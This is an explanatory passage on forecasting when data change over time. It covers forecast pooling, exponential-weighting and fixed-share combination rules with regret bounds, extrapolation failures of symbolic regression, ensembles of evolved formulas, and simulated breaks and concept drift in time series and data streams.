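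Choosing one window by a good rule is therefore a serious alternative. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* gives a 2026 example of how a rule can detect an outdated window, using 500 observations whose mean jumps halfway through. The rule compares how well the latest 250 observations match their own mean and the mean of all 500. The mean of all 500 fits them worse, by about a quarter of the squared jump. If this difference exceeds a set threshold, the rule drops the longer window.

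*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tested another rule for selecting the window in simulations. The selected window did about as well as the full sample when the relationship was stable, and it reduced the typical forecast error by at least 28% when the relationship shifted abruptly or smoothly. The baseline was again the full sample, which is easy to beat after a break.

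### Pooling models that leave out different things

Averaging over windows refits one formula to different stretches of data, but an ensemble can also combine formulas with different variables or structures. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, argue that this often works in economics because every economic model leaves something out and breaks affect different models at different times.

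Their argument is easiest to follow with two variables. Suppose the outcome is *y* = *w* + *z* + noise. The variables *w* and *z* are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.16. One analyst predicts *y* from *w* alone and another from *z* alone. Each omits a variable with a variance of 1, so each has an expected squared error of 1.16. The average of their forecasts misses half of each variable and has an expected squared error of 0.66, consistent with the identity for squared errors.

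Now the mean of *z* rises by 1. The model that uses *z* follows the rise, and its error stays at 1.16. The model that uses *w* is too low by 1 on average, and its error grows to 2.16. The average of the two forecasts is too low by 0.5, so its error is 0.66 + 0.25 = 0.91, still the lowest of the three. Hendry and Clements simulated this case with models fitted to 20 observations and got errors of 1.28, 2.24 and 0.95, respectively.

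If *z* rises by 2 instead, the model that uses *z* has an error of 1.16, the other model 5.16, and the average of the two forecasts 1.66, so the average is worse than the model that uses *z*. But nobody knows in advance which variable will shift. Suppose that *z* shifts by 2 in one year and then returns to normal, and *w* shifts by 2 in another year. Each model then has an error of 5.16 in one year and 1.16 in the other, or 3.16 on average. The pooled forecast has an error of 1.66 in both years, which makes it the best over the two years together, though not in either year alone. Hendry and Clements call this "insurance".

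This example also shows that the kind of change depends on which variables the analyst records. The equation for *y* stayed the same, so the rise in *z* is a covariate shift when the data include both *w* and *z*. But it looks like concept drift to an analyst who records only *w*, because the same *w* now goes with a higher *y*.

The benefit of pooling depends on how the missing variables relate to the included ones. When *w* and *z* are positively correlated, the model that uses only *z* gives it too large a coefficient, because *z* partly stands in for *w*. If *z* alone rises, this model predicts too much, while the model that uses only *w* predicts too little. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.75, these errors almost cancelled out. The pooled forecast had a squared error of 0.31, against 1.64 and 2.52 for the two models. With a correlation of −0.75, both models predicted too little,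 and the pooled forecast's squared error was 1.94, worse than the better model's 1.64.

Hendry and Clements also compared equal weights with weights estimated from past errors. In the simulation with a positive correlation, the estimated weights were slightly better without a shift (0.27 against 0.29) and slightly worse with one (0.34 against 0.31). Past data no longer justify the weights once the shift changes which model errs and in which direction. Qian and colleagues accept this as one reason simple averages do well, but add that these averages may look more robust than they are, because published comparisons usually start from forecasts that experts have already screened.

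### When one break hits every model

Pooling loses this advantage when a break shifts the outcome itself and none of the models accounts for it. The forecasts then all tend to err in the same direction, and as Hendry and Clements put it, "averaging will neither resolve nor exacerbate that problem".

They simulated this case by adding 0.8 to the outcome for the last 5 of 20 observations and for the period to be forecast. They fitted both models to all 20 observations, so the models' forecasts reflected part of the shift but were still about 0.6 too low. The pooled forecast was too low by the same amount.

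| Squared error | Model using *z* | Model using *w* | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Outcome shifts by 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.68 |

The shift added about 0.4 to every error, including that of the average. Pooling still helped after the break, but only because the two models left out different variables, which was also why it had helped before. A researcher who looked only at the second row might wrongly conclude that pooling had protected the forecast from the shift.

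Correcting the models can work better than pooling them. Hendry and Clements reworked a 1969 example in which Bates and Granger forecast the output of the British gas, electricity and water industries. The sum of squared errors for 1950 to 1965 was 263.3 for a straight-line trend and 84.4 for an exponential trend. Combining the two, with 16% of the weight on the straight line, lowered the sum to 78.8 because the straight line was usually too low and the exponential trend too high.

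Hendry and Clements then added each model's average past error to its next forecast. This lowered the exponential trend's total to 77.0, and no mixture of the two corrected forecasts did better. Applying the exponential trend to yearly changes instead of levels lowered the total to 59.0, which also beat every combination. A gain from pooling may sometimes be a sign that the individual models have biases the analyst could remove, though sixteen forecasts of one series are weak evidence for this.

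### Exponential weights

Equal weights stay the same however the members perform after a break. Online learning methods update the weights after every outcome. The members, usually called experts in this field, can be any forecasts, such as those from five evolved formulas.

The basic method is exponential weighting, also known as Hedge. With *n* members, each starts with a weight of 1/*n*. In each period the program collects the members' predictions and combines them using the current weights. When the outcome arrives, each member *i* receives a loss ℓᵢ, such as its squared error. The program then updates the weights:

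*v*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ) / sum over all members *j* of *w*ⱼ e^(−ηℓⱼ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the old weight, *v*ᵢ is the new one, and η is a positive number called the learning rate. A large loss reduces a member's weight, and the division makes the weights add up to one again. Bayesian model averaging is the special case where η is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a member assigned to the outcome.

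Researchers judge these methods by their regret, which is the combination's total loss minus the total loss of a benchmark chosen with hindsight. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) recounts that exponential weighting of *n* members has a regret of at most *c* ln *n* against the best single member. The constant *c* depends on the loss. For squared error, with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, *c* is 2 if the combination is a weighted mean and 1/2 if it uses a more complicated rule. With five members and a weighted mean, the combination's total squared error exceeds the best member's by at most 2 ln 5, or about 3.2, however long the series is. The bound requires no assumption about how the data arise.

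But one fixed member may be a poor benchmark when conditions change. Suppose exponential weighting combines two members, A and B, which start with equal weights, and the worse one's weight halves relative to the other's in each period. After 50 periods in which A is better, B has about one part in 10¹⁵ of the weight. If the relationship then changes and B becomes better, B's weight doubles relative to A's in each period, so the weights take as long to become equal again as they took to diverge, another 50 periods.

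This slow recovery is consistent with the bound. After 100 periods, A and B have each been wrong in 50, so a combination that has also been wrong in about 50 has done about as well as the best single member. A forecaster who switched from A to B at the right time would have avoided nearly all of that loss.

### The fixed-share rule

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem by returning a little weight to every member in each period. Their fixed-share rule first applies the exponential update above and then a second step:

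new *w*ᵢ = (1 − α)*v*ᵢ + α/*n*

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the total weight that the program redistributes equally among the *n* members. No member's weight can fall below α/*n*, so a member that has been wrong for years can still regain weight quickly. In the original version, each member shares its weight only with the others, which makes almost no difference. With α = 0, the rule is plain exponential weighting.

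In the example with A and B, let α be 0.02. B's weight never falls below about 2%, however long A is better, because the sharing step offsets the halving. After the change, B's weight rises to 5%, 10%, 19%, 32%, 49% and 65% in successive periods and passes 90% in the ninth.

| Periods in which A was better | Periods until B has half the weight: exponential weights | Fixed share, α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
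| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 50 | 6 |
| 200 | 200 | 6 |

The drawback is that B keeps about 2% of the weight even while it is clearly worse. B also recovers more slowly when the members differ less. If the worse member's weight falls by only about 7% per period relative to the other's, B keeps about 13% of the weight while A does better and needs 22 periods after the change to reach half. Random noise in the losses can delay the recovery further.

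### The bound against a changing benchmark

For fixed share, the benchmark is the best sequence of members with *k* switches, chosen with hindsight. This imaginary forecaster divides the *T* periods into *k* + 1 stretches and uses the best member in each. If α is set to *k*/(*T* − 1), Robinson and Herbster give the bound as

regret ≤ *c* × [(*k* + 1) ln *n* + *k* ln((*T* − 1)/*k*) + *k*]

The term with ln *n* is the extra loss from having to find the right member in each stretch, and the other two terms come from not knowing when the switches occur. With no switches, only *c* ln *n* remains, as before.

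With five members, 1,000 periods and four switches, the bracket is 8.0 + 22.1 + 4 = 34.1. For the plain weighted mean (*c* = 2), the total extra squared error is therefore at most about 68, or 0.068 per period. This is small if the members' squared errors are around 0.5, but too loose to be of much use to an investor if the members differ by 0.001. The actual extra error is often far below the bound, but the bound alone is no reason to expect good results on short or very noisy series.

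The bound above does not apply to some losses, such as absolute error, and the bounds for these are weaker. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) states that for bounded losses in general, the regret can grow roughly with the square root of *T* times the number of switches. Adding members also raises the bound, so *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026), which uses fixed share for inflation forecasts, recommends adding only members that contribute something.

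The analyst also has to choose α without knowing how many switches there will be. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) compared the rules on the same sets of forecasts. On its benchmark data, fixed share with α equal to one divided by the number of test periods reduced squared error by 13.5% relative to an unchanging base model, almost exactly as much as plain exponential weights did. With α = 0.01, which shared more weight than the data required, the reduction was only 12.0%.

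Fixed share helps only if the best member changes and the new one then stays best for a while. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) found that fixed share beat the best single forecaster of quarterly hard-drive failures by 394 to 420 units, depending on the settings. Each method's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcomes. With hindsight, the best sequence with three switches would have beaten the same forecaster by 355 units, and picking the best forecaster in every round would have beaten it by 491. Fixed share can do better than a sequence with few switches because it mixes forecasts instead of using one at a time.

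By contrast, switching between forecasters could gain almost nothing on the real data streams in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026), because the same forecaster was best in all four segments of each stream. Data can therefore change a great deal while the same member of the ensemble remains best.

### Combining windows online

The members can also be copies of one model fitted to windows of different lengths. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (Liu and Hsieh, 2026) applies fixed share in this way to investment portfolios. After a break, the portfolios based on short windows should do better for a time and gain weight. Once conditions settle, those based on longer windows can regain it. The analyst does not have to estimate when the break happened.

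In trading, however, changing the weights costs money. Suppose two members hold entirely different shares and neither trades. If the program moves all the weight from one to the other, the investor must still sell everything and buy the other portfolio, at twice the cost of a single full purchase. Liu and Hsieh therefore add a term for these costs to the bound and show that it cannot be made smaller in general. A high learning rate and a large α both let the weights move more from one period to the next. A strategy that reacts faster can therefore lose through trading costs what it gains in accuracy, as in the trading experiment of Martín and colleagues.

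The sharing step can cause unnecessary trades, because it moves weight to every member below the average. Robinson and Herbster analyse an alternative that raises only the weights below a minimum and prove that it needs less trading for the same protection. They also improve on fixed share for recurring drift by giving members that did well in the past a higher minimum weight, so the method can return to them quickly.

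### When every member is wrong

All these bounds limit how much worse the combination can be than a good choice among its own members, but not how large its error can be. If every member is bad after the change, even the best sequence of members is bad, so a combination can have zero regret and still be useless.

Suppose five formulas predict that a car will need between 24 and 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but with worn brakes it now needs 30. Any weighted mean of these predictions lies between 24 and 26, so it is at least 4 metres too short. Exponential weights and fixed share will both shift weight towards the formula that predicts 26, but their forecasts will still be too short. The analyst has to correct the forecasts or add a formula fitted to recent drives. If the new formula's predictions are clearly better than the others, fixed share can shift weight to it within a few periods.

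## Experiments on formulas whose true form is known

Researchers can test these ideas by generating data from a formula they choose, so that they know the right answer everywhere, including outside the range of the training data. The relationship stays fixed in these tests, so the tests measure the error caused by an unlucky choice of formula or by new inputs. They are not evidence about what happens when the relationship changes.

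### An exponential fitted to a quadratic

Fall and Gaba generated 50 points from the quadratic

*y* = −1.793 + 0.125*x* + 0.163*x*²

with *x* between −2 and 2 and a little random noise. They ran PySR on these points and then tested the formulas it found on *x* between 3 and 5. The accuracy-complexity front contained no quadratic. PySR's default rule chose an exponential.

They measured accuracy with R², which compares a formula's errors with the variation in the outcomes:

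R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their mean)

A perfect formula has an R² of 1. Always predicting the average outcome of the test data gives an R² of 0. A formula that does worse than that has a negative R², with no lower limit.

| Formula | Nodes | R² for *x* from −2 to 2 | R² for *x* from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.579 | 1 | 0.00 | −12.61 |
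| exp(*x* − 2.146) − 1.808 (PySR's choice) | 6 | 0.82 | −43.14 |
| sin(0.167*x* + 0.608) × (*x* − 3.148) | 10 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Outside the training range, the exponential's squared error was about 44 times that of always predicting the test average. The constant scores 0 on the training data because it is the training average, and −12.61 on the test data because the outcomes are much higher than in the training data.

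The rejected sine formula was also much more accurate on the training data, with about one seventh of the exponential's mean squared error. PySR's default rule traded a lot of accuracy for a formula with four fewer nodes. An analyst choosing among these three formulas by accuracy alone would have picked the best one.

The data near the edge of the training range could not have settled the choice between the exponential and the sine formula. Fall and Gaba fitted a curve to the ten points nearest *x* = 2 and estimated a curvature of −0.14, with a standard deviation of 1.22. The exponential's curvature at that point is 0.86 and the sine formula's is 0.22. Both are within one standard deviation of the estimate, although Fall and Gaba call the exponential's curvature inconsistent with the data.

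### A mean and a median of the three formulas

The three formulas can also show what combining would have done. This calculation is an illustration and not a result from the paper.

| | *x* = 4 | *x* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.32 | 2.91 |
| Constant | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| Exponential | 4.58 | 15.55 |
| Sine formula | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Mean of the three | 1.27 | 5.27 |
| Median of the three | 0.82 | 1.84 |

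At *x* = 4 the mean is almost exactly right, but only because the errors happen to cancel. The exponential is 3.3 too high, and the other two formulas are together 3.4 too low. At *x* = 5 the exponential is 12.6 too high and the other two are together only 5.6 too low, so the mean is 2.4 too high. The median is 1.1 too low. As *x* grows, a third of the exponential's error goes into the mean, but the size of that error does not affect the median.

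Over the whole range from 3 to 5, the mean has an R² of about 0. The median has an R² of 0.48, the same as the sine formula, because the sine formula always lies between the other two. Both are far better than PySR's choice, but neither beats the best formula. The median is reliable only if most of the formulas are reasonable. If two of the three had been exponentials like this one, the median would have been far off as well.

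### How common such fronts are

Fall and Gaba repeated the experiment with 20 equations of their own and five random seeds for each. The test range began at the upper end of the training range and was just as wide. In 22 of the 100 runs, the front contained both a formula with an R² below −10 and one with an R² above 0.5. The same happened in 49 of 100 runs on 20 equations from SRBench, a standard collection of test problems for symbolic regression.

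Under a looser definition, where one formula scores below 0 and another above 0.5, the counts are 57 and 80 runs. In 24 of those 57 runs, PySR's default rule picked a formula that failed badly. So a usable formula was often available, but the default rule often missed it.

To choose formulas better, they then tried a rule that compares each formula's slope and curvature at both ends of the training range with those of small curves fitted to the nearest points. On their own benchmark, designed to contain such fronts, the rule raised the share of runs with an R² above 0.5 from 14% to 34%. An existing rule, minimum description length, did as well, with 35%, without examining the edges of the data. It selects the formula that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its errors.

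On SRBench the new rule gained nothing. It and PySR's default both reached an R² above 0.5 in 60% of runs, and the new rule did better on 7 equations, worse on 10 and equally well on 3. The best rule also depended on the type of equation, as the median R² outside the training range on their own benchmark shows:

| Type of equation | PySR's default | Edge rule | Minimum description length |
|---|---|---|---|
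| Polynomial | −0.95 | −0.28 | 0.61 |
| Logarithmic | −8.42 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sine plus polynomial | −3.62 | 0.14 | −3.48 |
| Exponential plus linear | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Ratio of polynomials | −55.42 | −37.63 | −57.26 |

Each row covers only three to five equations, so the ranking within a row could easily change. The last row is still informative because all the rules failed badly on it. The fronts for those equations probably contained few usable formulas, which would have left an ensemble taken from them with few good formulas to combine.

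*Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the entries to a 2022 competition, which gave similar results for other programs. In the competition's extrapolation task, according to Fall and Gaba, 13 programs trained on *x* from −15 to 15 and predicted outcomes for *x* between 15 and 40. Most had a negative R².

The target was an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, plus a fast ripple of height 0.17. When Fall and Gaba ran PySR on it, the chosen formula had an R² of about −176 for all five seeds. R² can fall this low because the outcomes in the test range hardly vary. The typical error was about 1.6 on a curve that stays close to 1, which is still very bad, since always predicting 1 would have given an R² of about 0. None of the selection rules produced a good result, so at least part of the problem was in the search. The organisers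 suggested showing users several formulas with similar training accuracy and letting them judge which was most likely to extrapolate well.

### Keeping several candidates without averaging them

Keeping several formulas can show where a prediction is unreliable, even if it does not improve the prediction. In *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, Cham, Tama and Wang (2026) keep up to 24 of the equations that a large language model proposes during a search. They set the width of a prediction interval by how much these equations disagree.

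A common method, split conformal prediction, holds back some of the training data and finds the width that covers, say, 90% of the errors on it. In its simplest form it then uses that width for every input. Cham and colleagues use a width that varies:

interval at *x* = prediction ± *q* × *s*(*x*)

Here *s*(*x*) measures how far the retained equations' predictions spread around the main prediction at *x*, and *q* is set so that the intervals cover 90% of the held-back outcomes. The three formulas for the quadratic show why this helps. Their predictions all lie within 0.22 of each other at *x* = 0 but span about 17 at *x* = 5, so the interval would be much wider at *x* = 5.

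On a benchmark of equation-discovery problems, the fixed-width intervals covered the intended share of outcomes inside the training range but often too few outside it. The varying intervals substantially improved coverage outside the range without losing it inside. Cham and colleagues set the widths without using any outcomes from outside the training range. The usual statistical guarantee does not hold outside that range, so the improvement is an experimental finding. The width still does not reflect a mistake that all the equations share.

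The central prediction is still close to that of the single best equation. Cham and colleagues weight each equation's prediction by its fit and complexity, and nearly all the weight usually falls on one equation, as the theory of Bayesian averaging would suggest. They therefore compute the spread with a second, flatter set of weights, equivalent to weighting about eight equations equally. They also tried using a second language model to criticise the candidate equations and guide the search, but it did no better than a fixed summary of the current fits.

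One data set may contain more than one relationship, which is another reason to keep several formulas. In *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression*, Ikeda, Nomura and Hamano (2026) generated 40 points that imitate how two kinds of customer respond to a price *x* between 0 and 10. Demand falls in a straight line, 1 − 0.1*x*, for the first kind and follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(1.6*x* − 4)), for the second. At a price of 5, demand is 0.50 for the first kind and 0.02 for the second. Averaging the two formulas gives 0.26, which is a sensible forecast for a customer of unknown type but describes neither group.

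Ikeda and colleagues sort formulas into a grid and keep the best one in each cell. A formula's cell depends on which part of the data it fits worst, how many nodes it has, and how many logarithms and exponentials it contains. A formula that fits one group of customers well therefore does not have to compete with one that fits the other group. In the trial they show in detail, the method found the exact form of the relationship for both groups. In ten trials, two standard searches never had the S-shaped form among their top three candidates for the group that follows it.

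They also ran the method on real measurements of stars, whose brightness astronomers commonly model as a power of mass. Among the simpler formulas in one trial, those with this form ranked fourth and sixth by fit. A program that returned only the best-fitting formula would have left them out, while an astronomer looking through the list could recognise them.

### What makes formulas differ from run to run

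An ensemble can reduce only the part of the error that varies between its members. Kowaliw and Doursat (2016), in *Bias-variance decomposition in Genetic Programming*, measured this part for a form of genetic programming that stores each formula as a list of instructions instead of a tree. Their regression problems had noise-free outcomes and included a surface shaped like a Mexican hat and the distance between two points in one to five dimensions.

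For each problem they made 50 runs, each with a new training sample and a new random seed. They averaged the 50 predictions at each test point. What they call the bias is the squared error of this average, and the variance is the spread of the individual runs around it. By the identity for squared errors, the two add up to the mean squared error of a single run. Their figures can therefore also be read as an experiment with an ensemble of 50 formulas:

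| Problem | Functions available | Error of a single run | Error of the 50-run average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hat | few | 0.0486 | 0.0161 | 67% |
| Mexican hat | many | 0.0021 | 0.0002 | 90% |
| Distance, 3 dimensions | few | 13.90 | 6.51 | 53% |
| Distance, 5 dimensions | few | 16.40 | 11.27 | 31% |
| Distance, 5 dimensions | many | 5.97 | 1.53 | 74% |

Kowaliw and Doursat conclude that genetic programming has low bias and high variance, which favours averaging. Their figures support this less well for the harder problems. With few functions available, bias made up more than half of the error for distances in four and five dimensions. It also made up more than half of the error in recognising handwritten digits.

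They also asked where the variance came from. Giving every run the same training sample and changing only the seed made no significant difference on the two regression problems they tested and slightly improved results on the digits. On the Mexican hat, 16 times as much training data reduced the variance by about 40%, and they attribute the remaining 60% to the seed. Larger populations did not remove this variation.

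Repeated searches of the same data with different seeds can make fairly different errors, which is encouraging for anyone with only one data set. The three best formulas for the Mexican hat gave similar predictions but had little in common except that all depended on *a*² + *b*², where *a* and *b* are the two inputs. But noise-free data probably exaggerate the role of the seed, because they contain no chance patterns that all the searches might fit, which would make their errors more alike.

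### Gains on standard test problems

By 2000, researchers were proposing bagging and boosting to reduce the error of evolved formulas. Later work reduced the computation needed to build ensembles and compared them with stronger competing methods. Virgolin used the efficient bagging method described earlier to build ensembles of 50 evolved formulas, and compared them with the single formula from ordinary genetic programming on data sets whose true formulas are unknown. The table gives the median root mean squared error on test data over 40 runs.

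| Data set | One formula | Ensemble | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil noise | 3.359 | 3.082 | 8% |
| Concrete strength | 6.759 | 6.565 | 3% |
| Cooling needs of buildings | 2.041 | 1.801 | 12% |
| Heating needs of buildings | 1.267 | 0.961 | 24% |

The ensemble had the lower median error on all four data sets, but the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. In each case, the middle half of the ensemble's results covered a wider range than the difference between the two medians.

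Two of the more sophisticated searches for a single formula had significantly lower errors than the ensemble on heating needs, at 0.804 and 0.881. A third program, which builds one weighted sum of evolved terms, had lower median errors than the ensemble on three of the four data sets, including 0.546 on heating needs. Virgolin took that program's results from an earlier study and had only the medians, so it is unknown whether these differences are statistically significant.

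The gains from voting on yes-or-no classifications were just as uneven. On a radar data set, the ensemble's median accuracy was 89.6%, against 74.5% for a single formula. On a breast cancer data set, the ensemble's was 96.5% and the single formula's was 96.1%. A more elaborate program that returns a single model was significantly worse than the ensemble on a Parkinson's disease data set but significantly better on a sonar data set.

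Ensembles of 5 formulas mostly performed about as well as ensembles of 500. Many members were exact copies, and in ensembles of 50, removing the copies cut the size by 34% to 75% without changing the predictions. This fits the theory that adding members with similar errors does little to improve an ensemble.

The comparison also depends on the amount of computation. When Virgolin formed an ensemble from independent full searches, as few as two members were enough to do slightly better than one search, but this took twice the computation. When he shrank five searches so that together they used about as much computation as his efficient method, their ensemble was significantly worse on all four data sets than the formula from one full search. Splitting a fixed amount of computation among several searches can therefore make the members so much worse that averaging does not make up for it.

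Boosting adds formulas one after another, each fitted to the error that the previous ones left, instead of averaging formulas that each predict the outcome. *Random Symbolic Boosting* (Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo, 2026) generates a batch of random formulas at each step and, without evolving them, finds the weighted sum that best fits the remaining error and adds a tenth of that sum to the model.

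On 122 SRBench problems, their method ranked third in accuracy overall and first on the 60 real-world problems. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of several leading methods, including some that search for a single formula. Because each part of the method corrects the others, this result provides little evidence about whether averaging complete formulas works.

The correction steps can also fit noise. In a separate test on six data sets, Ortega and colleagues got a median R² of 0.973 on new data when they penalised large weights, but 0.429 when they ran all the steps without the penalty. The models from the version they chose for the benchmark had a median of 53,600 nodes in that test, far too many for anyone to read.

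In all these comparisons, as in Breiman's tests of bagging, the test data came from the same source as the training data. An ensemble that performed best in them could still fail on inputs outside the training range.

### When a single formula has the right structure

A formula with the right structure can extrapolate well from modest data. If PySR had found a quadratic for the 50 points, the noise would still have made its constants slightly wrong. A standard least-squares calculation gives this quadratic a typical error of about 0.14 at *x* = 5 and an expected R² of about 0.99 between 3 and 5. At *x* = 5, the mean of the three wrong formulas misses the true value by 2.4, and the median by 1.1. Adding more wrong formulas to the ensemble might reduce these errors by luck, but nothing in the training data would ensure it.

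*Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (Morales and Sheppard, 2025) looks for the right structure instead of just the lowest error. It first trains a neural network to predict the outcome. It then varies each input to that network while keeping the others fixed, and a second network proposes general forms for the input's effect, such as a logarithm or a sine. The program then merges these forms into one formula and tunes its constants.

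In tests with different amounts of noise, the method recovered the structure of the original equations more consistently than the six rival methods, which did not do so reliably. Its errors outside the training range were similar to or lower than theirs. This is good evidence for searching for structure when a compact formula exists. The advantage is less certain for data such as a share index, which may not follow any compact formula.

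A search finds the structure more easily when it can use functions that suit the problem. In the three-dimensional distance problem, Kowaliw and Doursat compared runs that could use the function √(*a*² + *b*²), which is part of the true formula, with runs that could not. The mean error was 0.41 with the function and 9.56 without it. For the Mexican hat, giving a single run more functions lowered its error from 0.0486 to 0.0021, while averaging 50 runs with the smaller set lowered it only to 0.0161. Most of the extra functions made results worse on average, so the gain came mainly from a few that suited the problem.

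Known theory can supply some of a formula's structure. In *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances*, Alexopoulos and Garnier (2026) start from an approximate physical formula for the frequencies at which very small objects resonate with light, and use symbolic regression only to find a correction to it. Giving the search the next term predicted by theory made the resulting formulas more accurate or more stable.

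An analyst who does not know the exact form may still know something about the shape of the curve. Shape-constrained symbolic regression requires a formula to rise, fall or bend in a given way over a chosen range. The program can check this with interval arithmetic, which bounds a formula's values over a whole range of inputs. The range can extend beyond the training data, so the program can reject formulas that behave impossibly there. For example, the straight line fitted to braking distances in town gives −15.7 metres at a speed of zero. A rule that distances cannot be negative would exclude it, even though no drive in the data was that slow.

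Fall and Gaba point out that such constraints work best when the analyst knows them in advance and the program can check them with little computation. A true constraint can still lead to the wrong formula. In their example, the quadratic rises and curves upwards everywhere between *x* = 3 and *x* = 5, but so does the exponential, which predicts very poorly. The much better sine formula bends very slightly downwards just before *x* = 5, so a strict rule that the curve must bend upwards would keep the exponential and reject the sine formula. A limit on the slope would have been more useful, because at *x* = 5 the quadratic's slope is about 1.8 and the exponential's is about 17.

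## Simulated breaks and drift

In a simulation, the researcher sets the date and size of a change and can generate the same series with and without it, so any difference in forecast error between the two versions comes from the change. Historical data don't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun 2008 without the financial crisis to see how large the forecast errors would have been.

A simulation can also vary a single property of the change. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) uses pairs of artificial data streams that start with the same relationship and end with the same new one. The switch is instant in one stream and spread over 10,000 observations in the other, so any difference in the results comes from the speed of the change. But artificial breaks are usually simpler than real ones.

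### The same series with and without a jump

Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, describe a free program that generates artificial time series. They used it to make five sets of 300 monthly series, each 12 years long, then generated the same series again with one jump in level, three times the series' median standard deviation. The program draws the random numbers for the series and the jump separately, so the two versions are identical until the jump.

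Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same month in the last year of training data. AutoETS fits an exponential smoothing model to the whole history and updates its estimate of the current level with each observation. NHITS is a neural network that takes only the last 18 months before the forecast as input.

The table shows each method's average absolute error as a multiple of the seasonal naive method's error on the training data.

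| Position of the jump | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 18 months before | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

A jump during the forecast period hurts all three methods, because none of them could have predicted it. A jump in the training data hurts the seasonal naive method only if it falls within the last 12 months. If the jump came six months before the forecast, 12 of the 18 forecasts repeat a value from the old level. If it came one month before, 17 of them do, and the extra error grows almost exactly in proportion to that number. Jumps long before its 18-month input do not affect NHITS, but its error almost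 triples if the jump came six months before the forecast. Its result for a jump 18 months before the forecast is uncertain, because it varied a lot between the five sets.

AutoETS uses the longest history, yet it is by far the most accurate method six months after a jump. Exponential smoothing gives recent observations more weight, so the estimated level can move quickly even though old data remain in the fit. A jump six years earlier still makes AutoETS slightly less accurate, perhaps because the fitted model then reacts more strongly to ordinary noise. The weighting of past data can therefore matter more than the length of the history.

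Sprangers and colleagues did not test an ensemble, but their figures put an upper limit on the error of a plain average of the three methods. The absolute error of an average is never larger than the mean of its members' absolute errors, so it would have been at most 0.85 without a jump and at most 1.74 six months after one. It could have been lower if the members' errors partly cancelled out, but forecasts that are still near the old level all miss in the same direction. The average would therefore probably have been much worse than AutoETS alone, which had an error of 0.96. The median might not have helped either, because two of the three methods were still badly wrong.

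An ensemble that weighted its members by recent accuracy could have moved from NHITS to AutoETS after the jump and back again within three years, but it would first have needed some months of outcomes. Using AutoETS all the time would have avoided this delay, but its error was 13% higher than that of NHITS when there was no jump. Choosing among the three would not have helped much in the first month, when even AutoETS had an error of 2.25.

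### Outdated weights on drifting streams

In a data stream, observations arrive one at a time, and the program predicts each outcome before learning from it. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) tested ensembles of 100 decision trees on 24 artificial streams of a million observations each.

Six of these streams came from SEA, a standard generator. It draws three inputs at random between 0 and 10. The outcome is "yes" if the first two add up to no more than a threshold, and the third input is irrelevant. The threshold moves from 8 to 9, then to 7 and then to 9.5, or through the same values in another order. The input distribution stays the same, so this is concept drift without covariate shift.

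The first two inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in a 10-by-10 square, so the share of "yes" outcomes is the threshold squared, divided by 200. When the threshold moves from 8 to 9, that share rises from 32% to 40.5%, and a classifier that was perfect before the move would be wrong 8.5% of the time. The next two moves change 16% and about 21% of the outcomes.

All the ensembles recovered quickly after each change, but Streaming Random Patches and Leveraging Bagging had the lowest scores immediately afterwards. Streaming Random Patches gives each tree a random subset of the inputs and weights its vote by its accuracy. Assis and colleagues suggest that it was slower to adapt because trees built on inputs that had become irrelevant kept large votes from their earlier accuracy.

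This explanation does not quite fit SEA, where the same two inputs are relevant throughout and only the threshold moves. The outdated votes could instead come from trees whose cut-off points suited the old threshold. Outdated weights also do not easily explain the result for Leveraging Bagging, which extends a method that gives every tree an equal vote. The Adaptive Random Forest ensemble also weights votes by accuracy but was not among the two slowest. Comparing the same trees with and without weights would help settle the question.

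Simple arithmetic shows that the mechanism is real. Suppose two equal groups of trees swap accuracies after 1,000 observations. If the weights reflect accuracy over all past observations, the outdated group keeps the larger vote for another 1,000. Exponential weights have a similar delay. If the weights reflect only the last 100 observations, the better group gets the larger vote after about 50. The fixed-share rule also shortens the delay.

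Weighting by accuracy can also speed up recovery. Streaming Random Patches had the highest scores on streams of simulated loan applications, where the approval rule switches between different inputs. Assis and colleagues suggest this is because trees that have the currently relevant inputs gain weight and come to dominate the vote.

The ensembles' results differed more under continuous drift than under abrupt changes. In one set of streams, where the regions belonging to each class moved steadily, Leveraging Bagging with standard trees was slightly behind the other ensembles at the slowest speed and about 20 percentage points behind at the fastest. The ensembles all had 100 trees, so the difference came from how they trained, updated and combined them.

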